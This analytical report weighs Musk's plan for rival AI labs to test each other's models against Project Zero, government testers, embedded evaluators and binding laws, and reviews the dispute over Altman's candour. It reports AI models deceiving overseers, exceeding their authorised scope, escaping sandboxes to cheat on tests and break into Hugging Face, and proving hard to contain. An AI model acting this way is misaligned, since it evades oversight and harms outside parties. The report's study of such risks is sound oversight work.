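AI labs, like oil companies, also have more secrets to protect than nuclear plants do. Michael Bromwich, who ran the US offshore drilling regulator after the 2010 spill, warned that an oil industry version of INPO could struggle because inspections might reveal confidential technology. Nuclear plants use a small number of well-known designs, so inspections there expose fewer secrets.

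Musk's plan has no equivalent of INPO's permanent staff, shared standards or insurer. It would also have trouble with newcomers, as INPO does now. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. A former NRC official told Camacho that newcomers have not yet seen INPO's benefits and are more likely to regard it as red tape. AI start-ups could easily take the same view of tests that delay their first product.

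### How Google reports flaws in competitors' software

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for security flaws in widely used software, including products from Apple, Microsoft and Samsung. It is closer to Musk's plan than INPO is, because Google competes directly with many of the companies whose products the team examines.

Project Zero reports a flaw privately and gives the company 90 days to fix it. If the company meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. TechRadar's *Google says it will start disclosing security issues much quicker than before* calls this the 90+30 policy. If the company misses the deadline, the team publishes the details without the extra wait.

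In July 2025 Project Zero added an earlier step as a trial. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the name of the company and product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025), announcing the change, explained that a flaw is fixed for users only when they have installed the update. Companies that use another company's component in their products often pass on a repair long after it is made.

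Google Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency* (2025), shows how often companies meet the deadline. By 3 November 2026, 63 of the flaws reported that year had been closed or had passed their deadline. Companies had closed 54 of them, or 86%, within 90 days. The share repaired could be lower, because "closed" includes cases in which a company decided that no fix was needed. The tracker also can't show how quickly companies would have acted without a deadline.

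Anderson's *Google Project Zero Adds 30-Day Grace Period to Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports that software companies had complained that 90 days was too short before Google added the extra 30 days. Some outsiders now worry that the disclosure period is too long. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) pointed out that AI systems are good at working backwards from a repair to the original flaw, and then finding similar flaws elsewhere.

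Another reader, Ian McKellar, raised the same conflict of interest that Musk's plan would create. Google benefits when Project Zero reduces confidence in a competitor's product, so McKellar thought the team's credibility depended on holding Google to the same standard. The team seems to do so, since its public tracker includes figures that reflect badly on Google. Five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's products, and Google had met the deadline in only about half of its cases, compared with 94% for other companies.

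Apple, Google's main competitor in phone software, accounted for 33 of the 44 flaws still within their deadline. Nearly all 33 were in Apple's image-handling software, and researchers who find one flaw in a piece of code often find more nearby, so the high count may not reflect bias in choosing targets. Even if it did, the flaws would be no less real. Any competent researcher can check them once the details are public, so Project Zero would lose much of its credibility if it made a false report.

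### What the AI plan could borrow from Project Zero

Musk's testers would have the same skill and motive as Google's, and a jailbreak is often as easy to reproduce as a software flaw. But his October plan includes no publication of faults, no deadline that would still apply if a developer refused, and no rule that testers must examine their own models in the same way.

Another difference is that Project Zero can test products already on sale, so a company can't stop it by refusing to cooperate, and its reports don't usually delay a launch. An AI lab would need its competitor's permission to test an unreleased model. It might soften its report to keep that permission, or exaggerate faults to delay the release.

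The labs could easily copy the early notice. A week after a competitor reported a serious fault, they could publish the model's name and the date of the report, then add the details once the developer had fixed the fault. The deadline could often be shorter than 90 days, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it for everyone at once. Developers can't do this for models that users have already downloaded.

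Some details should stay secret even after a repair, since a prompt that extracts weapon instructions from one model may also work on another. An independent evaluator could reproduce the fault and publish only how serious it was and whether the developer had fixed it. Labs testing a competitor's model could also run every test on their own latest model and publish both results. If both models behaved the same way, a lab that called its competitor's model dangerous would have to explain why its own was safe to sell.

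## Who decides whether a faulty model is released

In the United States, the developer decides whether to release a faulty model, and Musk's plan would mostly leave it that way. He would bring in the government only if a developer ignored a reported fault, but the government has no general power to stop a release. A developer can stop its own model, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Evaluators inside the labs now have far more access than a competitor would get in a week, but they can't block a model either. Some of the most serious incidents happen before release, when Musk's check would not yet have begun.

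### How OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the successor was mainly meant to be better at handling tasks without human help. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had scrapped the launch, and the company confirmed it the same day.

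*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala), it was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done.

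A competitor might have missed these faults because they concern how a model behaves during long tasks, which is hard to test in a week. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so a competitor could at least have compared the two models, but only if it had suitable tests ready before the week began.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company decides whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. OpenAI began rewriting these rules in August 2026, and it is unclear who made the final decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Everyone in the process the framework describes, however, works for OpenAI or sits on its board.

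OpenAI had reasons to be careful that week. The Hugging Face breach was two months old, and the White House was about to host the heads of the leading AI companies. OpenAI also lost less by shelving the model than it might seem, since it had released three other GPT-6 models that month. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in the newsletter *AI #195*. Still, OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own tests, without an order from any outsider.

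Evidence of the opposite behaviour appeared the next day. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach. In emails the newspaper saw, executives pushed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

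### Why a careful company may still release too early

A company that decides for itself mostly counts its own losses. Suppose that releasing a model on time is worth V to the company, that a known fault has a probability p of causing a serious accident, and that the accident would cost the company L and everyone together H. If a delay would remove the danger, the company gains by waiting when

p × L > V

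Society gains by waiting when p × H > V. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is $30 million, L is $1 billion and H is $20 billion. The company then gains by delaying only if the chance of an accident is above 3%, while society gains if it is above 0.15%. Between those two figures, even a company that judges the risk correctly and acts in its own interest will release the model.

Legal liability narrows the gap by raising L. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, whose plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks liability and regulation are both necessary because the public bears the costs of the developers' decisions. Musk's plan would also raise L if the reports became public or could be used as evidence in court, because a developer that had received a written warning would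 struggle to claim it didn't know about the fault.

### What the US government can do if a developer refuses

In Musk's July version, the government acts when a developer won't fix a reported fault. The order that Trump signed on 2 June gives it few means of doing so. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, Trump rejected an earlier, more ambitious draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks, his former AI czar, had reportedly raised concerns.

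McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the final order asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before they give other partners access. The order also tells national security agencies to create a framework for evaluating the risks. Developers may decline to share their models, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licences, permits or advance clearance for AI models.

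If one lab reported that another was about to release a model that helps people build nuclear weapons, officials could therefore ask for a delay but would need another law to force one. Ten days after Trump signed the order, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and Anthropic shut them down for everyone. But export controls are a clumsy way to get a fault fixed, because they govern who may use a model.

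Six companies made further promises on 29 September in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company. The accord calls for internal controls, outside audits and a board committee to review progress. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism.

In December the companies agreed on deadlines. Each is to hire an external auditor and form a team to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. Musk's company had thus accepted outside auditors three weeks before he told Isaacson that competitors should do the testing.

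### Whether officials can judge a model

The record of government testers suggests that officials have the expertise Musk says they lack. The US testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under its earlier name, CAISI, it found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the user's session. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes that work and says the company fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK's AISI has similar agreements with the labs and had early access to Claude Opus 4.5.

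The American centre's independence is a bigger worry. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A politically convenient verdict on a model could do as much damage as an uninformed one, particularly if the president's allies or opponents own the company.

### Binding duties in Europe and the US states

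The European Union has the clearest legal power to stop a model. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect in August 2026. They cover only the European market, so a company could withdraw a model there and keep selling it in the United States.

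Most companies rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. In 2025, Musk's company signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. OpenAI (2026) has published a governance framework that explains how its practices fit the code and California's law.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety rules, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state can fine developers that break these duties, but developers don't need its approval to release a model, so one could disclose a serious fault and launch the model the same day.

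Other states are moving in the same direction. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, lists OpenAI's support for laws or bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. He also endorses four bills that California's legislature had just passed, two of which concern outside assessment of AI. SB 813 would let the state designate organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set independence rules for AI auditors. Musk's plan has no such rules for competitors, although they need them more than auditors do.

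### Competitors compared with other checkers

The table compares the competitors in Musk's plan with government testers and with independent evaluators who work inside a lab.

| | Competing labs | US and UK government testers | Evaluators inside labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | High, since they build similar models | High in weapons and hacking, where some knowledge is secret | High in tests for deception and loss of control |
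| Independence | Gain from a rival's delay | Sell no models, but answer to politicians | Sell no competing models, but need the lab's permission |
| Access | About a week, at an undecided level | By agreement; up to 30 days early under the US order | Weeks or months, often including unreleased models |
| Right to publish | Not part of Musk's October plan | Publish some findings | Publish, subject to redactions |
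| Power to stop a release | None | None in general | None |

Competitors do best on skill, though probably by a small margin, and worst on independence. The last row is the same for everyone, so in practice it matters more who hears about a fault and how much pressure they can put on the developer.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The comparison with banks overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its behaviour, while METR can only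 advise and publish.

Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these agreements differ considerably.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the systems meant to control them. They will look at training, testing and use inside the company, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may say publicly how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may not publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI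 formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run and will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.

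Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can read the models' full reasoning and will study at least one model that only OpenAI's employees can use. They take no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves each of them in advance and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

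OpenAI can also ask Transluce for redactions, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. If Transluce found that such a model was deceiving its supervisors, it could not tell the public. It would tell the board's Safety and Security Committee, which gets the complete report. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Transluce has no power to stop a release itself, but it can bypass OpenAI's executives and take its findings to the committee.

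Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this closely resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest, even if it has refused once.

Safety researchers complained that these arrangements fell short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce itself says its access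 is not comparable to an employee's.

The critics are right about the promise, but even the narrowest of these pilots gives testers more access than Musk's plan would. Under his plan, a competitor would have a week with a nearly finished model, while Apollo will have four months with training data, earlier versions of models and records of suspicious behaviour. OpenAI can show Apollo this material more safely because Apollo does not build a competing model.

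Redaction is acceptable in return for that access if readers can tell what they are missing, and the right to describe its effects helps them do so. Delay is harder to judge. In its principles for outside assessors, OpenAI asks for time to fix the problems they find before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Google's Project Zero also gives companies time, but they can't extend the deadline by doing nothing.

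### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Evaluators who depend on a company's permission can lose it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes making much of this compulsory for frontier labs. His proposed legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

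OpenAI wants compulsory national rules too. Lehane would apply them to the few well-funded labs building the most capable systems and spare start-ups.

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit, often against newcomers. Large companies can more easily afford audits and lawyers. The power to block risky training could also stop a challenger that was about to catch up, and Anthropic would no doubt have a say in what counts as risky.

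The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. The waiting period would mostly bind the leaders, since a company far behind the frontier wouldn't have a much stronger model to wait for. A law limited to frontier labs would also spare most start-ups, at least until one of them succeeded. The main danger is that if officials can't judge a model's risks themselves, they will have to rely on the companies' experts, and regulators often become captured this way.

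Musk's objection that officials can't judge models therefore makes Sacks's objection more serious. But it doesn't support Musk's alternative, in which established labs would test a newcomer's product directly and decide among themselves what to report. If the worry is that leading companies will use safety to hold back challengers, cross-lab checks remove officials, the only participants who might protect the challenger.

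Amodei's plan also requires less expertise from officials than Musk assumes in his objection. Evaluators inside the labs would do most of the technical work, and someone with authority would act on their findings. A fixed wait would require even less judgement, although somebody would still have to decide when one model is "much stronger" than another. The plan's main weakness is that American law provides for almost none of this yet, and Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of September.

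### The Hugging Face breach

The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an internal test in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they escaped to cheat on the test. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called the attack a "wake-up call" and expected such attacks to become very common.

Musk's check could not have prevented this, because it starts about a week before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about all tests of a finished model. It adds that a misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by questioning a model. Apollo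 has an interest in this conclusion, since it offers the kind of evaluation it recommends, but the sequence of events in July supports it.

Models in development can be more dangerous than finished ones. They may not have completed their safety training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* acknowledges, and developers deliberately test the limits of what they can do.

In August OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It then built offline training environments and had its strongest models attack them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI strengthened the defences before it resumed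 training. The exercise was a good one, but the results show how hard such models are to contain.

Lehane wrote in September that OpenAI had also introduced a compulsory alignment test before staff could use Astra widely internally. He wants the law to require that organisations be told promptly when a model breaks into their systems during development. Musk's plan would need a similar requirement to cover a case like Hugging Face, where the victim was the first outsider to discover the fault.

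### Models that stay inside the company

Musk's check would not cover a model that is never sold. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

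Keeping a dangerous model off the market protects the public from people who would misuse it. It protects much less against a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because the model can still write the company's code and help train its successor. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

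Strict checks at release could make this problem worse. A lab that expects competitors to find faults and delay its product has more reason to keep the model to itself and use it for research, which can still give it a lead over them. The public would then see fewer dangerous products but know less about the most dangerous models.

An earlier check would have to begin when a lab starts a large training run, or before its staff can use a new model widely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, which outsiders could examine one at a time. Amodei's waiting period also applies before release. California requires large developers to send summaries to the state describing the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

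Competitors are badly suited to these earlier checks, since a lab that let a rival watch its training would reveal how it improves its models. The weekly calls could still help if a model escaped from a sandbox. Its lab could tell the others how the model got out, and they could check their own sandboxes the same day.

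## Musk's charge that Altman is deceptive

Several people who worked closely with Altman have also accused him of misleading colleagues, and one confirmed the accusation under oath. But no court has found that Altman deceived Musk. Musk sued OpenAI, dropped his fraud claims days before the trial and lost in May 2026 because he waited too long to sue. He also competes with OpenAI and sells computing power to Anthropic, which gives him reasons to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI. Most of his plan for checks between rival labs could work even if their chief executives distrust each other.

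### The remark

*Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Musk called Altman "so deceptive" when Isaacson asked whether the two could discuss this kind of coordination. In July, Musk had been ready to talk to Altman if necessary.

Altman had called Musk a bully two weeks before the podcast came out, which may have contributed to the change. Losing the lawsuit doesn't explain it, because the verdict came two months before the July interview.

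Musk's hostility is much older than either interview. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) notes that he calls Altman "Scam Altman". Isaacson saw the anger first-hand while writing Musk's biography. He said Musk went into what people around him called "demon mode" whenever he talked about feeling betrayed by Altman (Webull, *Elon Musk's Biographer Explains How Sam Altman Triggered Elon's 'Demon Mode'*). Musk's anger seems sincere, but that doesn't make the charge true. Two words on a podcast are too vague to check, though Altman's former colleagues have been more specific.

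### The board's statement of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. It said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. They had dealt with him directly, so their opinion carries weight. But they gave no example, and they acted without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond.

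The next day Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the board had dismissed Altman over a breakdown in communication, not over wrongdoing or the company's finances, safety or security. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back. Altman did not answer the accusation in detail, but said he welcomed an independent review. The employees' support is weak evidence that he was candid with the board, because most of them had never seen him deal with it. Many also owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed.

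Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, gave examples on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The last is the most serious of the three because it goes beyond leaving something out. OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name to get started quickly and had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues, and pointed to the results of the independent review.

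### Sutskever's memo and other colleagues

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, also voted to dismiss Altman. Before the vote, he wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Lawyers in Musk's case questioned Sutskever about the memo under oath on 1 October 2025. He confirmed that this had been his view and said he had kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions disappear.

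The testimony is good evidence that Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had stopped believing Altman, but weaker evidence of what Altman did. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever acknowledged that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. He said the episode taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge. He also changed sides within days of Altman's dismissal, publicly regretting his part in it and signing the employees' letter.

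Sutskever now runs a competing lab, Safe Superintelligence, but he wrote the memo while he worked at OpenAI, and he still had a financial interest in the company when he testified. Self-interest therefore doesn't explain his accusation very well.

In *The Optimist*, her 2025 book on Altman, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey describes an incident particularly relevant to safety checks. She writes that Altman told Murati the legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need to go before the company's safety board. Murati asked OpenAI's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that. It may have been a misunderstanding. Either way, a competitor could not have caught the error as Murati did, because it could not have asked OpenAI's lawyer.

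In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in support of Musk's lawsuit. In an accompanying declaration, one of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" and accused him of lying to staff about how much he knew of agreements that barred departing employees from ever criticising the company. Altman had said in May 2024 that he was embarrassed and had not known that OpenAI could threaten to take back shares from people who refused to sign. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI this power. Executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read, so the signature shows only that he could have known. OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements.

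Amodei, who would have to take part in Musk's calls, may have similar doubts. StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*, a summary of a podcast about a New Yorker investigation, mentions that Amodei kept notes on Altman's behaviour while working at OpenAI. The summary is a weak source, and Amodei now runs OpenAI's strongest competitor.

### The law firm's review

After Altman's return, two new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary on 8 March 2024 and announced the same day that Altman would rejoin the board.

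According to the summary, the old board dismissed Altman because of a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust", not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman said that day that he should have handled a disagreement with one former director with more grace and care.

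OpenAI has relied on the review ever since. The review is good evidence that the board had not discovered a hidden danger or financial misconduct, but it does little to answer the charge of deception, because the summary doesn't address whether what Altman told the directors was true. A chief executive can mislead a board without doing anything that obliges it to dismiss him. OpenAI has not published the full findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers examined each incident in Sutskever's memo.

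### Musk's lawsuit

Musk first sued Altman and OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, then moved the case to federal court that August. He said Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had accepted about $38 million in donations from him on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a non-profit, and had then built a business out of it. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) describes him as accusing them of shifting to moneymaking "behind his back". OpenAI denied promising to stay a non-profit forever and said Musk had wanted control of the company for himself.

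Fraud was the claim closest to Musk's podcast remark. In California, a plaintiff alleging fraud has to prove that the defendant knowingly said something false, intending it to be believed, and that the plaintiff reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. A broken promise is fraud only if the person who made it never intended to keep it.

Musk's best evidence dates from September 2017, when OpenAI's founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they worried Musk would end up with absolute control, and that Altman's stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to a non-profit. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", and Brockman gave similar assurances, according to Finviz's *The Idea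 Of Elon Musk 'Under Oath' Excites Sam Altman* (2026).

Brockman's private notes from that autumn look bad for OpenAI. He considered telling Musk that they were committed to the non-profit and added that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". By "b-corp" he meant a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* also quotes this line. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI's leaders had made "knowingly false assurances".

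The notes record Brockman's thinking and don't prove what Altman intended. OpenAI said Musk's lawyers had taken the notes out of context. The company also created its for-profit subsidiary not three months later but in 2019, after Musk had left the board. Altman's message isn't much of a promise, because someone can be enthusiastic about a structure in September and abandon it when money runs short. The message would be deceptive if he was already planning the change, and the notes are a reason to suspect he might have been.

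The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, thought this evidence strong enough for a trial but never ruled on whether it proved fraud. In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring because Musk "has not demonstrated likelihood of success on the merits", as Fortune (2025) reported. In January 2026 she said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about the non-profit structure, according to Scarcella (2026). These statements are compatible because sending a case to trial requires only that a reasonable jury could believe the plaintiff. OpenAI called the suit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment, in a statement carried by LegalReader's *Federal Judge Says Elon Musk Can Press Legal Claims Against OpenAI* (2026).

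### The dropped fraud claims

Days before the trial, Musk withdrew both of his fraud claims with the judge's agreement (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026). In his filing, he said he wanted to "streamline the case" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI*, 2026). He kept two other claims: breach of charitable trust, which means using a charity's assets for something other than their intended purpose, and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else.

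That may well be true. Fraud is hard to prove, and the remaining claims suited Musk's stated aim of recovering money for the charity. He had also told the court that he would seek no award for himself or xAI, according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026). But withdrawing the fraud claims meant the jury would no longer have to decide whether Altman had knowingly lied to him, so even a complete victory for Musk would not necessarily have settled that question.

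### What the trial heard about both men

The trial began in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk testified that the others had duped him and that Altman "stole a charity". His lawyers argued that the founders had treated the non-profit as a shell and moved its staff and technology into the business. One of the lawyers, Steven Molo, said that OpenAI had abandoned safety and open-source development and enriched insiders after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023.

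OpenAI's lawyers attacked Musk's honesty in return. They argued that he had himself supported a for-profit subsidiary, that his donations came with no conditions, and that he sued because OpenAI had succeeded without him, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He had launched his own for-profit AI company about a year and a half before going to court, and he admitted on the stand that it had partly copied OpenAI's models. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella testified that Musk never complained to him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment.

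On the last day of testimony, lawyers for the two sides argued over whose statements were less accurate. The judge stepped in and called the trial "a giant irony". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that the trial had exposed the flaws and outsize ambitions of the few billionaires steering AI. That seems a fair summary of three weeks in which each side called the other hypocritical.

### The verdict and the appeal

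On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk had wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's non-profit foundation. He had also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to undo the for-profit structure.

The verdict form shows the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026). They did not decide whether Altman had betrayed the charity. They also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival business, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes.

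To find that Musk sued too late, the jurors had to believe that he had noticed the conduct he was complaining about more than three years earlier. That makes it hard to argue that OpenAI concealed its change of direction from him until 2023. It is still possible that somebody misled him in 2017 and that he realised it a few years later.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes posts in which he wrote that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity" and that the only question was when they had done it. He is right that the court never ruled on the substance, but the timing was a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on the facts. The judge suggested as much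 when she said, according to Fortune (2026), that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

There is no known report that Musk has filed the appeal. If he files and wins, he would probably get a new trial on the two charity claims but not on fraud, so this case is unlikely to produce a ruling on whether Altman deceived him.

### Altman's answer in autumn 2026

Altman does not appear to have answered the podcast remark publicly. His most recent comments on Musk come from the Vanity Fair interview in which he called Musk a bully and said that "once in a while you got to punch a bully back in the nose", according to Welch (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a ‘Bully’*. He said "of course" when asked whether he would still work with Musk. He thought AI companies had a "window" in which to band together on safety.

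Altman also said that his statements on the subject had been "unbelievably consistent over the last decade". That partly answers people who call him deceptive, but consistency in public wouldn't disprove Toner's and Sutskever's complaints, which are mostly about what he said in private.

Altman can be hostile too. In February, he posted that he was excited to get Musk under oath at the upcoming trial and called it "Christmas in April". Still, of the two men, only Altman offered to cooperate in October. He gave up nothing by making the offer, and Musk could test it by proposing a date for the first call.

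### Musk's interests

Musk benefits if customers and regulators distrust OpenAI. In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relays a report by The Information, based on five anonymous insiders, that Musk told Cursor's staff his AI company had fallen behind and that he was not used to losing. They were to help him catch up with OpenAI and especially Anthropic.

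His companies are also still fighting OpenAI in court. In June a San Francisco judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had induced an engineer to steal xAI's trade secrets (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). It was the second time the case had failed. OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay $1 million in legal fees (Stanciuc, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, 2026). In a separate case in Texas, SpaceXAI objected to Apple's deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. SpaceXAI settled with Apple in September but is still pursuing its case against OpenAI (Law360, *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*).

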